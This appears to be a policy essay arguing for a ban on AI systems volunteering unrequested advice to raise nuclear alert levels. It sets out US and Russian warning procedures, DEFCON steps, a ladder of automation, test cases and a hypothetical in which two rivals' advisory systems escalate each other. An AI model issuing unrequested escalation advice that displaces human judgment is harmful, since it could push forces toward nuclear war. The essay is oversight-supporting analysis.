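# Banning autonomous escalation recommendations in nuclear command systems: scope, drafting and verification

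## How a warning becomes a change in nuclear alert status

States with nuclear weapons keep them at different degrees of readiness and raise that readiness when they fear an attack. They do this through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s, and armed forces now want artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of the work. Several governments have promised that a human will decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Those promises do not cover the earlier step of a machine advising commanders, unprompted, to put nuclear forces on higher alert. Any ban on such advice would have to fit the existing chain of detection, assessment and consultation, of which the American version is the best known to outsiders.

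### The parts of NC3

The American system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). They include warning satellites and radars, fixed and flying command posts, land lines, radios, and receivers aboard the vehicles that carry the weapons. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. Situation monitoring, which includes missile warning, gathers and assesses information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning produces and revises the war plans. Decision-making covers review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction carries out their decisions, and force management keeps weapons and crews supplied, trained and ready.

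Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, separates this machinery from the authority behind it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through an established line of command. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority. A general who may order bomber crews to their aircraft has part of the authority, while the display that shows the general an incoming missile is part of NC3. The Pentagon can replace the display without changing anyone's authority, so new software could change how officers reach decisions without changing the rules about who decides.

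The boundary of NC3 is hard to draw. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that most of its systems also serve conventional forces, and Shanahan adds that many sensors and networks outside the formal system feed into it.

### From the satellite to the President

Two commands handle most of the early steps. NORAD, which the United States and Canada run jointly, warns of attack on North America. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) directs American nuclear forces and prepares the President's options. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) reconstructs what the two commands and the President would do if Russia fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Its times are expert estimates by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, not an official schedule.

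| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the hot exhaust and send the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the President on the threat and the options, and makes a recommendation |
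| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The President hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The President gives the order to the Pentagon's war room, which checks the President's identity |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the weapons and send the launch signals |
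| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

STRATCOM defined three jobs for the first few minutes of a warning in a 2011 instruction, which later orders may have replaced (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*). Detection means distinguishing a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means identifying which launches threaten American interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres, from computer to computer or by voice. STRATCOM conceded in the instruction that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero.

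The main safeguard is "dual phenomenology", the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. Satellites detect heat and radars track solid objects, so a single natural phenomenon is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Saltini and colleagues describe software that raises an alert automatically when the data cross preset thresholds, and they write that American practice requires two independent sensor systems to agree first. In Blair's timeline, however, STRATCOM's commander gives the President a recommendation before the radars that watch for ICBMs have reported. The satellites report at minute 1 and those radars only from minute 10.

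Warning for troops and bases overseas follows a looser standard because missiles there have short flight times. Hayes quotes STRATCOM as accepting more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a regional missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to one. The regional and strategic systems use the same satellites, so the more error-prone regional reports and the reports that reach the President are based partly on the same data.

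Officers confer while the sensors are still reporting. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes NORAD's command director calling the sensor sites while the Pentagon opens a conference with the other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the 1980 report of Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater's investigation for the Senate, describes three levels of conference. Duty officers begin with a missile display conference, which ends when NORAD's commander judges whether a threat exists. If there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference adds the President. In 1979 officers held 78 display conferences on possible threats and two threat assessment conferences, and by October 1980 nobody had ever convened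 a missile attack conference. The names have since changed, and STRATCOM's 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

Forces can start to move well before the President joins. One stated purpose of the threat assessment conference was to direct early steps that would help forces survive an attack. A declassified record at the National Security Archive, apparently from March 1980, shows bomber command readiness changing at 21:30 and an airborne command post rolling at 21:32, the minute the conference opened. The conference ended five minutes later because the Soviet test missiles had come down in Kamchatka. In June 1980 a duty controller at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, sent crews to start their engines because of a faulty display. Hart and Goldwater found that his standing instructions told him to alert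 the bombers on any indication of attack. A second command post, in the Pacific, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference's routine procedures were still under way.

Very few people advise the President on how to respond to a warning. Brookings (2020) describes the President meeting with the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and other commanders to work out a response. In Blair's account of the fast case, about a dozen senior figures may join the call if they reach a line in time, and they listen in silence unless the President asks for their views. STRATCOM's commander has roughly a minute to describe the threat, the options and their consequences, and to make a recommendation. If software had shaped that recommendation, hardly anyone on the call would have time to question it.

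The order then goes to the crews as a coded message, which Blair estimates is half the length of a tweet. They must receive, decode, validate and authenticate the message, and operate the permissive action links, which are coded locks on the weapons. According to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), STRATCOM requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will do all this within the time limit.

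### Launch on warning

Launch on warning is the option of launching missiles after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. It matters most for missiles in silos, whose positions an enemy knows. In the half-hour timeline, detection, assessment and the first briefing take about ten minutes. Sending the order and launching the missiles takes about another ten, from minute 17 to minute 27. That leaves the President about seven minutes to think, and less if the briefing runs over.

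The deadline exists largely because of the missiles in silos. In Blair's reconstruction, American submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, so a President willing to rely on them would not have to decide by minute 17. There would still be some pressure to act quickly, because Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from enemy submarines could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, and leaders would want to use those while they still worked. Such missiles can also arrive much sooner than ICBMs. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that the Pentagon once telephoned William Odom, a White House aide, about a launch off Oregon that turned out not to have happened, and that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

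### Alert levels and who may raise them

A missile in flight is only one reason to raise the alert level. STRATCOM uses "strategic warning" to mean any notice that an enemy may be about to start hostilities. This notice usually comes from intelligence and can arrive minutes, days or longer in advance. The best-known American nuclear alerts, in 1962 and 1973, arose from political crises with no missile in the air, and leaders had hours or days to consider them.

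Alert status means how ready nuclear forces are for use. The United States expresses it in defense readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, which the Joint Chiefs introduced in 1959. The Joint Chiefs wanted one scale so that they could direct every command quickly and clearly, as a memo that The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) reproduces explains. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* lists the steps:

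- DEFCON 5: normal peacetime readiness
- DEFCON 4: more intelligence work and tighter security
- DEFCON 3: readiness above normal
- DEFCON 2: a further increase, short of the maximum
- DEFCON 1: maximum readiness

Two "emergency conditions" are separate from the DEFCON scale. They apply when missiles are already in the air, and when either takes effect, the remaining forces go to DEFCON 1 by definition.

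The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs set the DEFCON level, The Aviationist reports. In October 1973 the Joint Chiefs authorized a worldwide alert at the direction of the White House, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Commands can be at different levels. In 1962 Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 while most other American forces stayed at DEFCON 3. Some commanders can also act on their own authority. NORAD's commander, for example, may declare an air defense emergency when an attack looks probable. Under Pentagon procedures at the National Security Archive (1977), a senior commander's declaration of DEFCON 1, or request for it, is grounds for an emergency telephone conference, with an early call to the President's national security adviser. The system thus already provides for advice to escalate, and the procedures are written on the assumption that a named officer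 gives it.

The effects of a change in alert status depend on the level and the forces involved. According to Smithsonian Magazine, one DEFCON 3 order restricted the movements of the President and Vice President, shut the blast doors at NORAD's mountain headquarters and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert. In 1962 SAC kept B-52 bombers in the air. Commanders can also scatter bombers among more airfields, send submarines out of port and call crews back from leave. Some of these steps happen without an announced change of DEFCON. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) recounts that in November 1979, after NORAD's computers wrongly showed a mass attack, missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and a command post took off, all within about six minutes. A rule that covered only the five DEFCON levels would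 miss most of these steps.

Lowering an alert can take longer than raising it. Strategic Air Command left DEFCON 3 a day after the 1973 alert began, but the Sixth Fleet, in the Mediterranean, did not return to normal until 17 November. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, observe that states have rarely raised nuclear alert levels since 1962. A rival that sees a state raise its alert level therefore has few routine cases to compare it with and good reason to assume the worst.

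Russia and China disclose much less. Russian forces use a scale that runs from constant to full combat readiness. In February 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered the country's deterrent forces onto a "special regime of combat duty". The phrase matched no familiar step on the scale, and outside analysts could not agree on what had changed. China's military numbers its readiness grades, with the first grade the highest. For most of its nuclear history China appears to have stored warheads apart from missiles. If so, a serious alert would have meant bringing the two together, which is slower and more visible than starting a bomber's engines. Saltini and colleagues write that China's NC3 is simpler than the American or Russian system and has less Cold War hardware, which makes new technology easier to install.

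### Where software and AI come in

A human is in the loop when an action cannot happen until that person approves it, regardless of who or what proposed it. The SAC controller who ordered crews to start their engines was in the loop, and he still would have been if a machine had proposed the order.

A decision-support system is software that gathers, assesses or presents information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. Saltini and colleagues give American examples, including programs that characterise threats from sensor data and others that track the readiness of the forces. Software at STRATCOM and NORAD sets out options and their consequences for leaders, and another program composes the launch message once a human has decided. Setting out options for a commander is much closer to giving advice than counting ready bombers is.

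Sources from 2025 disagree on whether these systems already use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (June 2025) reports that 30 specialists who met in Washington in February broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC2 and NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Saltini and colleagues wrote in July that cutting-edge AI was highly likely to be in the process of being integrated. In September Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures.

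Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. The Washington workshop included "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules people have written, and participants said American early warning uses this kind to combine data from several command centres. They thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in training data, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Shanahan seems to mean the newer methods. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with testimony he quotes himself. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to humans. Cotton declared this intention without naming the systems.

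The July estimate is an inference, and some of the evidence for it is stronger than the rest. Cotton's description of AI as "central" to NC3 modernisation is directly relevant, but the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let American nuclear laboratories test their models are much less so, because they concern laboratory research rather than missile warning.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two programmes that are more clearly defined. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi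 describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the incoming data. As she presents them, both programmes would help establish what is happening but would not recommend a response.

The rest is guesswork, some of it well informed. Saltini and colleagues expect a new Navy data link to include AI, although its maker, BAE Systems, does not mention any. They also expect decision-support AI to recommend courses of action within moments, while human commanders make the final decision. They base this on STRATCOM's stated priorities and hints in official documents, and do not name any AI system in service that does it.

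## What counts as an autonomous escalation recommendation

Advice to raise the alert status of nuclear forces, or to take another step that brings nuclear use closer, is an escalation recommendation. Officers give such advice as part of their jobs. It becomes an autonomous escalation recommendation when a machine forms it and delivers it without a human having asked for it or judged it first. Three tests separate this act from the many other things that software does in NC3, and an output counts only if it meets all of them:

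- Prescription: the output tells someone what to do, instead of describing what is or may be happening.
- Initiative: nobody requested the output, and nobody judged it before it reached a person who could act on it.
- Readiness: following the output would make nuclear forces readier for use.

### How the tests work

Under the prescription test, most warning software does not make recommendations. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe programs that apply fixed rules to sensor data, identify a missile's launch and path, and send the result to human operators for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. In both cases, people decide how to respond. Expert systems apply stored specialist knowledge to new situations, and some of them do produce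 recommendations. The test is hardest to apply when an output describes a situation in terms of what officials are supposed to do about it.

The initiative test excludes advice given in answer to a question and advice that a person has examined before passing it on. An officer who asks whether to disperse the bombers has already decided that the matter is worth considering, whereas unrequested advice can lead people to consider a higher alert that no human had thought of.

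A recommendation counts as requested only if a human asked for it about the situation at hand. If switching on a program counted as a request, or giving it a standing instruction to send advice whenever tension rises, no output would ever be autonomous. A system's answer can also go beyond the question. If an officer asks how many bombers are ready, and the system gives the number and suggests dispersing them, the officer did not request the suggestion.

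To judge a machine's advice, an operator needs time, information and the power to stop it. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, suggests that Russian early-warning operators have less than this. The system moves from one threat level to the next automatically, while the operator reports through a separate channel that a warning has gone out and may argue that it is a mistake. The designers once planned a visual channel in which operators would help to evaluate the situation, but it was later dropped. They argued that highly qualified people had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be in an emotional state. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, is less certain about the procedure. He thinks command centres may have to confirm an alarm before the General Staff receives it, but that the most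 serious alarms may go up automatically and be evaluated afterwards. Both papers describe warnings rather than advice, but if a machine's advice were sent up the same way, an operator who could only object afterwards would not have judged it before it was passed on.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, expect different agencies in large bureaucracies to build their own AI systems, so a leader might receive competing machine recommendations or one blended from several. A staff officer could edit three outputs into one paragraph without ever considering whether the advice is right.

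It also matters who receives the advice. Advice that goes only to an analyst whose job is to check it has not yet reached anyone who can act on it. Rank is a poor guide to who has that power, since in June 1980 even a duty controller could send bomber crews to start their engines.

The readiness test covers changes of DEFCON and unannounced steps, such as dispersing bombers or joining warheads to missiles. It also covers launching, the furthest step. In Russia the test would cover the "preliminary command", an order from the national leadership that Podvig describes as bringing the launch system into working condition. Until leaders give this command, the forces physically cannot carry out a launch order.

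Advice to recheck a sensor or telephone a rival government falls outside the readiness test. Steps that serve several purposes are harder to classify. Tanker aircraft, for example, refuel both nuclear bombers and ordinary fighters, so moving them may or may not affect nuclear forces. Under a workable reading, a step counts if it changes what a state's own nuclear forces can do or how soon they can do it. The test has to exclude effects on a rival's forces, because almost any military move in a crisis might lead a rival to raise its own alert level.

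### A ladder of outputs

The ladder below ranks machine outputs by how much of a decision they take over, from least to most, using the dispersal of bombers as an example.

| Output | Example | What humans still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | "Heat source at this position" | Work out what it is, what it means and how to respond |
| Classifying | "The heat source is an ICBM" | Judge the threat and decide how to respond |
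| Estimating threat | "Probability of attack 0.93" | Think of possible responses and choose one |
| Listing options | "Disperse bombers; start engines; wait for radar" | Compare the options and choose |
| Ranking options | The same list, best first | Accept or overrule the ranking |
| Recommending | "Disperse the bombers" | Approve or refuse |
| Acting unless vetoed | "Dispersal order goes out in 60 seconds unless cancelled" | Notice and intervene in time |
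| Acting | The system sends the dispersal order | Nothing |

Specialists generally see more danger at the higher levels. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop considered early warning a lower-stakes use of AI and planning, targeting and decision support riskier. They were also less worried about outputs that humans could check without time pressure. Mishra and Reiner expect future military systems to generate and evaluate several courses of action within seconds, which would put them at least at the ranking level. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that AI in NC3 can give decision-makers "actionable recommendations" alongside its analysis.

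The ladder of automation levels doesn't distinguish between output a person requested and output a machine volunteered. A machine may recommend an action because an officer asked it to, or list options without being asked. A ban on autonomous escalation recommendations therefore covers only the recommendations that people neither requested nor checked.

Most existing promises draw the line one step higher, between recommending an action and taking it unless a human vetoes it. Erskine and Miller similarly separate systems that act on their own from decision-support systems, which predict or recommend while humans make the final decision. If a machine advises a commander to disperse the bombers, the commander still has to approve the dispersal and so remains in the loop, however the advice arose.

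In its 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, US Strategic Command promises to keep a human in the loop wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Read strictly, "informing" could require a person to stand between the machine and what the President hears. But the promise might not cover a machine's advice to disperse bombers, because dispersal is not the use of a nuclear weapon and the advice might go to a general who never consults the President. Su and colleagues find that neither nuclear-armed states nor others have fully spelled out which actions must remain under human control.

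Erskine and Miller suggest that regulators have paid so little attention to advice because they associate harm with the weapon and overlook the reasoning that comes before its use. Erskine and Miller also warn that leaders could remain formally in the loop while doing little more than endorsing outputs they cannot understand or audit.

### Eight cases

| Case | Output | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
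| A | A sensor alarm reports a launch | Outside | It describes an event |
| B | A red display reads "probability of attack 0.93" | Disputed | The wording is descriptive, but the colour may imply a response |
| C | A summary says the situation meets the criteria for a higher alert level | Disputed | The wording is descriptive, but the criteria exist to trigger a response |
| D | An officer asks for options and gets a ranked list | Outside | The officer asked |
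| E | A system advises, unasked, that bombers disperse | Inside | It meets all three tests |
| F | A conventional-war system gives unrequested advice that would change nuclear readiness | Inside if readiness would rise | The effect matters, whatever the system's label |
| G | A system advises lowering the alert | Outside | Readiness would fall |
| H | A staff officer's general chatbot suggests raising the alert | Depends | What the officer asked, and whether anyone judged the answer |

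The unrequested advice to disperse bombers (E) is the central case. Dispersal would make the bombers readier for war, and a rival would see them move. Both would be true even if there were a good reason to disperse them, as there may be, since bombers spread over many airfields are harder to destroy.

The ranked list (D) falls outside the definition only because an officer asked for it. It is otherwise close to a recommendation, since the top item is the one the software rates best. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a similar hypothetical case. After a Chinese nuclear first strike, the President orders a response that will not escalate the war further, and a commander has an AI model assess a series of strike options. Although humans have set the question and the aim, the order and framing of a list could still steer the choice,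 and participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop wanted more psychological research on how people react to such patterns. Officers who request a ranked list every hour could also make the initiative test meaningless in practice.

A system built for conventional war (F) might advise arming a squadron of fighters that can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs and putting it on short notice. Its designers may never have thought of it as part of NC3. The workshop participants warned that AI could spread between conventional and nuclear work in this way, even without any agency of its own, because the two share so many systems. A ban that applied only to systems labelled nuclear would miss this advice. American policy widens that gap. Su and colleagues point out that the Pentagon requires a human in the loop for nuclear decisions but only "appropriate levels of human judgment"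 for autonomous conventional weapons. A ban that covered every unforeseen effect would be unfair to designers, so the reasonable standard is whether a competent planner could have foreseen that nuclear readiness would rise.

Advice to lower the alert (G) falls outside the ban because the ban concerns escalation. Such advice can also be wrong, and following it during a real attack could leave forces exposed. But if a system recommends a lower alert every hour during a crisis and then stops, commanders could take the lack of a new recommendation as advice to stay at the current level, or even to go higher. Advice to keep an already high alert in place would also fall outside the ban, since following it would not raise readiness.

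The chatbot (H) is a difficult case because it may have no connection to NC3. Erskine and Miller report that in 2024 Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model promoted for planning military operations, and that Anthropic made its Claude models available to American defence and intelligence agencies. They do not report that anyone has used these tools to advise on nuclear alerts. If a staff officer asks a chatbot whether to raise the alert, the answer falls outside the ban because the officer requested it. If the officer asks only for a summary of the night's intelligence and the chatbot adds that forces should go to DEFCON 3, that recommendation is unrequested. The officer has judged it if they weigh it and put it forward as their own view, but if they paste the summary into a commander's briefing without reading to the end, they have delivered an autonomous escalation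 recommendation, probably without knowing it.

### When a description works as advice

The red display (B) and the summary about criteria (C) contain no instruction. Both could still have the same effect as one.

The clearer example is the summary "the situation meets the criteria for DEFCON 3." A military that writes criteria for a higher alert level has already decided, at least provisionally, what to do when a situation meets them. The machine supplies the missing fact, so if the criteria are binding, its summary is nearly equivalent to "go to DEFCON 3." If commanders treat the criteria as one consideration among several, the summary leaves them more to decide.

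The display takes a little more unpicking, because a probability alone does not settle what to do. Let *p* be the probability of attack, *L* the loss from being unready for a real attack, and *N* the cost of raising the alert needlessly, including the risk of provoking a rival. On a simple calculation, raising the alert is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently *p* > *N* / (*N* + *L*).

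If being unready is nine times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold for going on alert is 0.1, and if the reverse is true, it is 0.9. The figure of 0.93 leaves the officer to compare the two mistakes, but the designers may already have made that comparison when they chose the colour. If they chose red to mean "serious enough to act on", they set a threshold that implies a view of how bad each mistake would be, and the display doesn't show the officer that view.

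Forecasts can work in the same way. The Heritage Foundation describes a model that predicts how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Each number describes how likely a response is, but showing similar forecasts beside every available option would come close to ranking the options.

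Podvig reports that Russian early-warning alarms carry labels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". After the General Staff's command center receives and validates an alarm, its duty officer contacts the national leadership, whose first available step is to issue the preliminary command. The label is not an instruction to raise readiness, but it enters a procedure in which the next major decision is whether to raise it.

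One response is a narrow rule about wording. It would prohibit unrequested outputs that explicitly recommend an escalatory step, but would still allow the display and the summary. Engineers could apply it by checking the messages a system can produce, and militaries could leave their warning systems unchanged. But a designer could comply by replacing "raise the alert" with "alert criteria met". That might even make matters worse, because an officer can ask for the reasons behind advice, while a status report looks like a fact.

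The other is a broad rule about function, which would prohibit any unrequested output that officials, given their training and orders, would take as a call to raise readiness. It would cover the summary, and also the display if officers had learned to treat red as a signal to act. But such a rule could also ban early warning. In 1980 the Strategic Air Command controller was under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so even a plain sensor alarm (A) worked as a prescription, and a strict functional rule would have banned it. Nuclear states are unlikely to give up early warning to comply with a rule about advice. The same screen might also be lawful in one headquarters and unlawful in another, depending on standing orders that outsiders cannot read.

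A rule about wording could treat the summary and the display differently by also prohibiting unrequested outputs that refer to alert levels or to the criteria for changing them. This would cover the summary but not the alarm. It would cover the display only if the display's colours corresponded to alert levels or named steps, so the rule would miss some implied advice. It is still the better compromise, because an engineer can apply it without predicting how every officer will react. People choose the standing orders that turn a bare alarm into an instruction, and a military can change those orders without changing its software.

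### Perimeter and the difference between advice and launch

Russia's Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the best-known automated nuclear system. Its purpose is to make retaliation possible after an attack has killed the leadership or cut its communications, rather than to recommend escalation. Podvig describes command missiles that would transmit launch orders directly to individual silos, bypassing the normal chain of command. If Perimeter worked without people, it would belong at the top of the ladder, because it would act without advising anyone.

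How automatic the system is remains uncertain, and the people who worked on it contradict one another. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it and that nobody needed to push a button. He added that it was off in peacetime and came on only in a crisis (Hines and Mishulovich, *Summary of Interview*). In 1993 Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his team had designed the automatic trigger, but that the head of the General Staff had rejected it and it "was never realized" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Surikov also said that Korobushin was the general who had advised against the trigger.

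Other testimony is conflicting. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had studied automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several other interviewees said the trigger was in place for use in crises. These accounts are recollections, and the interviewers often recorded them as notes.

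Podvig also draws on Soviet documents, which show officials in the 1980s discussing an automatic mode. Leaders would switch it on in a "threatening period", after notifying the adversary to discourage a strike on the leadership. The idea lacked support among senior leaders, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and order the launch. Podvig does not know how much freedom the crew of the reserve command post would have had. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise describes Perimeter as passing launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

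The present system is harder to judge. Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018, according to War on the Rocks, but neither description makes clear what humans do in it. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that its central component uses AI software, but he calls the claim unconfirmed and says official sources disclose almost nothing about how the system works. The best-supported view is that the Soviet version kept a human in the decision to launch, but it remains unclear whether the Russian version does.

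A ban on autonomous escalation recommendations would affect the preliminary command, the step before Perimeter's launch function, but not the launch function itself in either form. The preliminary command raises the readiness of the forces and authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, if the post confirms nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Podvig stresses that the threshold for giving this command is "not prohibitively high", because it is not a launch order. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) explains that in the Soviet design early warning alone could lead to the preliminary command, but a launch had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Russia's doctrine now allows for launch on warning, although Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed. If he is right, the first harm from a false warning in Russia would be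 raised readiness, and unrequested machine advice to issue the preliminary command would be an escalation recommendation of the most serious kind.

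## The argument for treating it as a minimum red line

A minimum red line is a prohibition meant to hold even where states agree on nothing stricter. The argument for drawing one at autonomous escalation recommendations has four premises:

1. Raising the alert status of nuclear forces is itself a dangerous act, even if nobody intends to launch a weapon.
2. Machines will sometimes advise it wrongly.
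3. People under pressure will often follow the advice.
4. Forbidding the advice costs little, because humans keep the information behind it.

If these hold, a state that lets machines volunteer such advice runs some extra risk of nuclear war and gains little by it.

Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that an AI program combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have reported the false attack of November 1979 as real. Someone had loaded a training tape into a live warning computer, and a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack. Lin also considers AI badly suited to judging an enemy's intentions, because nobody can check its answers against a known truth. Advice to raise an alert usually depends on judging those intentions.

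Human deference is harder to predict. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong output. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* warns that overwhelmed operators may in effect hand their judgment to the computer. By contrast, Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023) reports that many of the experts in two tabletop exercises preferred traditional systems to AI. The argument still holds if some officers do not defer, as long as deference is common.

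Critics have more to say about the danger of alerts and the cost of the ban.

### What alerts have done

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. American forces went to DEFCON 3 on 22 October, when President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade, and Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 two days later. Washington meant these steps as precautions, but they also put many more armed weapons in the hands of tired people who expected a war.

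On the night of 25 October a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and the pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors headed for the runway, believing that war had begun. An officer drove out flashing his lights to stop them. Two days later an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet far east, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that his side could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

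The same crisis weakens the case for simply trusting human advisers more than machines. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recalls that almost all of Kennedy's advisers, including the Joint Chiefs, recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions. Soviet submarine commanders nearby had nuclear-tipped torpedoes and might have used them in response. The bad advice did less harm because Kennedy had almost a week to question his advisers before he announced the blockade instead.

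During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Richard Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire in Egypt. In response, a few senior officials met at the White House late on 24 October, without Nixon, and put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3 by about midnight. They intended the alert as a signal, but according to Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, it puzzled the Soviet leaders, who had not decided to send troops. Some proposed mobilising in reply, but Brezhnev decided not to respond.

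*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. In 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise named Able Archer, and Moscow responded by making its nuclear forces readier for use. Citing a 1990 review for the White House, Schwartz and Horowitz think the program's bias contributed to the scare, though historians still dispute how alarmed Soviet leaders were. The episode is nevertheless a close precedent for what the ban concerns, although VRYAN estimated the risk and people decided what to do about it.

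Alerts have uses too. Dispersed bombers and submarines at sea are harder to destroy, so an enemy has less to gain by striking first. A visible alert can also show that a state is prepared to fight. Egypt withdrew its request for Soviet and American troops soon after the 1973 alert. Henry Kissinger, who had chaired the White House meeting, considered the alert a success, but if Israelyan is right, nobody had decided on the Soviet intervention it was meant to deter.

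The argument for the ban holds even if alerts are worth their risks on balance, because raising one can still be dangerous enough that a person should have to propose it. Under the ban, commanders could disperse their bombers as before.

### When two states' systems react to each other

Alerts are most dangerous when each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Suppose two rivals each have software that watches the other's forces and sends commanders unrequested advice.

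1. A storm is coming, and South sends its missile submarines out of port early.
2. North's system detects the departures, matches them to a pattern that would precede an attack, and advises dispersing the bombers. The duty general agrees, because dispersal looks like a cheap way to protect them.
3. South's system detects the bombers leaving their bases. It advises moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons, where North could easily hit them.
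4. North can no longer locate those missiles. Its system advises putting the crews of its own silo-based missiles on shorter notice.
5. South's system calculates that North can now launch within minutes, and advises South's leaders to let reserve command posts order a launch if the capital is destroyed.

Every report in this sequence is accurate. The submarines left port, the bombers dispersed and the missiles moved. The only error is in each system's inference about why the other side acted, so better sensors would not have helped. By step 5 both states also have real grounds for fear, because each rival is readier to fight than it was that morning.

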